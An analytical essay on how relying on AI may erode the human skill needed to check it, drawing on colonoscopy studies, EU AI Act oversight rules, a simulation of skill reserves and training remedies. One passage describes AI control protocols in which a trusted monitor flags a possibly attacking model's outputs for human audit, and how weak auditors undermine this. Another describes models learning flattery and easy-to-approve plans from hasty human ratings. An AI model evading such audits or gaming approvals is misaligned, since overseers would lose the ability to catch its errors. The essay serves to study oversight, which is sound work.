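Doing a task and checking someone else's work draw on overlapping skills, but one ability can decline without the other. An engineer who has forgotten how to write a certain function may still notice that an AI's version is wrong, because recognizing a mistake is often easier than producing the right answer from scratch. But a plausible, finished answer can also lead a reviewer to miss a problem they would have found working alone. Tests of unaided performance could therefore overstate or understate the damage to supervision.

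In colonoscopy, the skill needed to check the AI is unusually close to the skill needed to work without it, because the doctor has to spot any growth the AI fails to mark. But doctors may search differently when the AI is on. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using it. A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors there found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. It suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. If that is right, doctors using AI can miss dangerous growths even when their unaided skill is intact.

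People who check AI's writing and code also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users treated fluent prose or citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed code was correct because it passed its tests. These are failures of supervision, but nobody has shown that lost skill caused them.

Delegating work to AI may also erode what people know that the AI doesn't, and that knowledge is the main reason to have a person check its work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes research by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but their answers more alike. People lost some of the knowledge that the AI lacked, and groups working with AI ended up far less effective than groups without it.

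A full test would follow the same people over time to see whether delegating work to AI weakens their unaided skill, and whether that makes them miss more AI errors. No published study seems to do this. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that researchers have yet to measure how people's ability to detect errors changes over the long term, and outlines how they could. Researchers would measure a team's expertise before it gets an AI system, record how much its members rely on the system and how much they still practise, and periodically test them without it. Planting known errors in the work would show exactly which ones the team misses. Studying only real failures wouldn't be enough, because a difficult task can cause both the failure and the poor response to it.

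The closest study under way may be *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, a registered trial in which junior and expert lawyers draft sections of patents and critique existing drafts, both with and without AI. They do this twice, three months apart, and raters judge the quality without knowing which drafts were written with AI. The registration describes the design but reports no results. Including critiques improves on testing people only on their own drafting, though it will reveal most about supervision if the drafts contain the kinds of mistakes that AI makes.

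## What follows for human oversight

Rules that rely on people to check AI generally assume that those people are able to do it. One example is the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves strangely, "remain aware" of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The *Article 26* page requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

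Neither article addresses what happens to that competence once AI does the routine work. On a strict reading of Article 26, someone who has lost the skill no longer has the necessary competence. But the article doesn't require anyone to test for this, and an organisation that checked an overseer's qualifications only on appointment could easily miss a later decline.

The EU's 2026 amendments don't fill this gap. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies must support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee "any specific level" of it in any individual. Even a guaranteed level of AI literacy wouldn't ensure skill in the task, since a doctor can know a lot about AI and still miss a tumour.

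The amendments also delayed the oversight duties. The National Law Review reports that the duties will start on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Regulators therefore have about a year to decide what evidence of competence they will accept.

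*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It distinguishes between taking over from a failing system, which requires a current picture of the situation, and detecting errors, which requires the ability to recognise them. An overseer who can't recognise errors won't know when to use a stop button.

### Why a better checker can leave people less skilled

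Li Gan and Eric Gan, in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model how much skill an organisation would choose to keep when its staff check work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes breaks down. The organisation pays for practice and training, and bears the cost of any errors that get through. It knows that skills fade, and minimises its total expected cost.

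The hit rate is the share of errors that the checkers flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that they flag by mistake. Both matter, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. A standard measure called d' (pronounced "d-prime") combines them:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. Suppose people working without the checker catch 50% of errors and have a 5% false-alarm rate:

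- Without the checker, d' = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645, and d' squared is 2.71.
- A checker that adds 6.25 to d' squared brings it to 8.96, so d' = 2.993.
- At the same false-alarm rate, z(hit rate) = 2.993 − 1.645 = 1.348, which is a hit rate of 91.1%.

The squares can be added only if the people and the checker supply independent evidence. If they tend to miss the same errors, the combined result is worse.

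The same formula explains why a better checker makes human skill less valuable. In the model, people with no training in the task catch 12.6% of errors on their own. The table compares them with the trained people in the example, again at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Automated checker | Untrained people catch | Trained people catch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 50.0% |
| Adds 6.25 to d' squared | 81.7% | 91.1% |
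| Adds 16 to d' squared | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Gan and Gan simulated organisations with three different checkers, each of which fails after a long period of uninterrupted work. Training is worth 37 percentage points when there is no checker, but only half a point with the best one. An organisation with the best checker therefore has little reason to pay for training, except as insurance against the checker's failure.

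| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation whose settings Gan and Gan chose for illustration, including a 15% loss of skill per period and a checker that is unavailable 20% of the time. If outages were rarer, the organisation would have even less reason to prepare for them.

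The organisation bears all the harm from missed errors and still chooses to let skill decline, so the choice isn't careless. A better checker also lowers its total expected cost, which is about 62% lower with the best checker than with the weakest, starting from the same level of skill. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest, even though it does much worse when the checker breaks down. This trade-off is worthwhile unless errors are more frequent or more harmful during breakdowns. They could be more frequent, for example, if a single software update both disables the checker and introduces new bugs.

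An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it. Liability rules could correct this, but if regulators wanted organisations to keep a reserve of skill, they would still have to require it, even of those that already bear all the harm.

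A regulator could require organisations to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. In the simulation, this requirement adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one. Even then, the organisation with the best checker spends about a third less than the one with the middle checker. If real costs are similar, companies can use the savings from better AI to pay for keeping people in practice.

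The model's main result can reverse if skilled people benefit more from a good checker than unskilled people do. The model also leaves out automation bias and assumes that the organisation notices when the checker has failed.

### Holding skill in reserve

Retraining people after the checker fails doesn't protect the work they review in the meantime. Suppose a team needs 1 unit of skill to meet its target, loses 10% of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods before new training takes effect. If the team starts with 1 unit, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729. To have 1 unit left in the fourth period, it must start with 1/0.9³ = 1.372 units, 37% more than the minimum. It can start with less if people regain skill by checking manually during the breakdown, or if other trained staff arrive sooner.

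An organisation can also compensate for reduced skill. In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker can raise its detection rate at the start of a breakdown from 21.5% to 50.6% by accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, though it then holds back more sound work. It could also use a second checker or wait until the first is running again. A software team can often stop merging code in the meantime, but a hospital can't always postpone a diagnosis.

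Some AI safety plans also depend on people's skill. In work on AI control, developers assume that a model may be trying to cause harm and build safeguards that should hold anyway. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) proposed having a weaker, trusted model choose suspicious outputs for people to audit, assuming that an audit would reveal an attack. Gan and Gan point out that such a plan becomes less safe if the auditors' skills decline, even if the monitor and the number of audits stay the same. In their illustration, the organisation with the middle checker would need more than six times the skill it keeps to catch 99% of attempts, with 5% false alarms, when the automated checker is down.

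### Hasty approvals

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and suggest that poor oversight could also make the AI worse. Developers often train models on people's approvals and ratings. A tired reviewer may approve an agent's plan because it reads well. If training rewards that approval, the model may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

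This is plausible, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred models that flattered them. But they present it as a potential feedback loop and don't show it happening with agents. It could also happen without any loss of skill, because a tired expert's approvals would be just as misleading.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and its user has to follow a plan as it unfolds, and that agents are changing too fast for research on their users to keep up. These are good points, but their evidence of serious harm is weaker. It includes people's own reports and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, neither of which shows that anyone missed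 more errors. The Norwegian and Japanese colonoscopy studies, which found no clear loss of skill, give the objection more support than Mitchell and colleagues do.

Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that an AI's explanations can be wrong and can sway users before they have formed their own opinion. A better interface also can't make up for an exhausted or unqualified reviewer. I find this convincing about explanations but less so about automatic tests, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend and which can catch an error even if the reviewer is unskilled.

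The most optimistic objection is that AI will become so well aligned with what people want that it won't need close oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this and that current rules require oversight anyway, but a legal requirement doesn't show that oversight is useful. A better reply is that someone has to decide when a model is reliable enough to leave alone, which itself requires difficult checking.

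### Ways of keeping people in practice

The most direct remedy is to work regularly without AI, as some Anthropic engineers already do. The best evidence for it comes from aviation. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flight practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. The study was observational, so the pilots who practised more may have differed in other ways.

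Rotating people between work with and without AI should provide practice and reduce fatigue. Two colonoscopy studies came close to testing rotation. The Polish doctors' unaided detection fell even though they worked without AI on some days, while the Japanese doctors, who used AI in only half the rooms, showed no such decline. Some unaided work may therefore not be enough to maintain skills, or people may need to put real effort into it.

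Simulators let people practice on rare problems without putting anyone at risk. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical training in which simulation combined with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. A software company could similarly ask engineers to find bugs in past versions of its code. But exercises teach people to handle the problems that the exercises' designers thought of, and may leave out much of the variety of ordinary work.

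Managers can measure reviewers' skill by planting known errors in real work, which could also make up for the practice reviewers lose as the AI's own errors become rarer. They also need to count false alarms, or a reviewer could score well by flagging everything. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could distinguish a team that catches 50% of errors from one that catches 90%, but it could not reliably detect the decline over one period of the simulation. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without overseeing the AI any better.

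Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This prevents the AI's answer from anchoring theirs and gives them practice in forming their own. A yes-or-no diagnosis may take only a few seconds, but a large code change could require them to design a whole solution, which would use up much of the time the AI saved. Research on such measures suggests that they can reduce overreliance, but it doesn't show that they preserve skill for years. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies but report no trial of how well any combination works.

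Simply telling people to check everything is unlikely to help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### Minimum practice in reactors and cockpits

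Some industries already require a minimum amount of practice. According to Gan and Gan's account of the US rules, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an annual operating test and practise specified abnormal events each year, if necessary on a simulator. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

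The reactor rules are the better model for AI oversight because they include tests as well as a minimum amount of work. Three takeoffs and landings are weak evidence of whether a pilot can diagnose an unusual failure, and Casner and colleagues found that pilots' skills were weakest in diagnosis.

US aviation also shows how a policy of encouraging practice can fail. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency wasn't in a good position to determine how often pilots did so. An AI company that encourages engineers to code by hand but never records whether they do would have the same problem.

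Gan and Gan suggest that each person who checks AI work should do a minimum amount of unaided checking, take periodic tests on cases with known answers, and work under supervision for a while after falling below the minimum. The organisation would set the minimum according to how many errors it needs people to catch. A fixed number of hours could be too low for one job and more than another needs.

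### AI checking AI

The strongest reply to the paradox is that this practice may be unnecessary if AI can do the checking. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed code changes before they are merged. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and estimated that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they reached users.

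All of those bugs had got past the company's existing checks, so catching about a third of them would have been a real improvement. But the sample excludes bugs that people caught and Claude would have missed, so it can't show whether Claude or people are better reviewers. Anthropic also doesn't give a false-alarm rate for this analysis.

AI review also helps less if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. Claude now both writes and reviews code at Anthropic, so the company can't assume that Claude's review is independent evidence that the code is correct. Using a different model as the reviewer might help, but two models can still rely on the same incorrect documentation.

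AI has more difficulty checking work when there is no test to run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would average 50%. The paper estimated that human researchers would agree 77% of the time.

The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which research will succeed. It also uses only judgements the researchers felt strongly confident in, so it may leave out the harder comparisons. A commenter on the LessWrong post *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the models also had too little opportunity to think. More effort might change both scores. For now, AI is a poor substitute for experienced researchers on this task.

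Anthropic has more encouraging results on smaller research decisions. It took 129 moments when a researcher was about to go off course and asked models what to do next. Its Mythos Preview model's suggestion was rated better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time by another Claude model that could see how the session had turned out. On a separate set of moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the judging model rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. AI can therefore correct some human mistakes in research, but a person who always followed its advice would also give up many good decisions.

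If AI does most of the checking, people won't need to find every bug, but they will need to judge whether the AI checkers work. They will have to test the checkers on cases whose answers they can establish independently, and repeat the tests as the work changes, because a checker can lose accuracy without anyone noticing. They will also have to decide whether the tests cover what matters. An AI can confirm that accounting software passes all its tests, but someone who understands accounting still has to notice that the tests leave out a tax rule.

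An organisation needs fewer people to oversee the checkers than to review every change, so it could let many reviewers' skills fade without much harm. The remaining experts would need enough practice to recognise unfamiliar errors and enough authority to stop work when they don't trust the checkers. They would also have to train their successors, who can't learn the job only by approving the AI's results.
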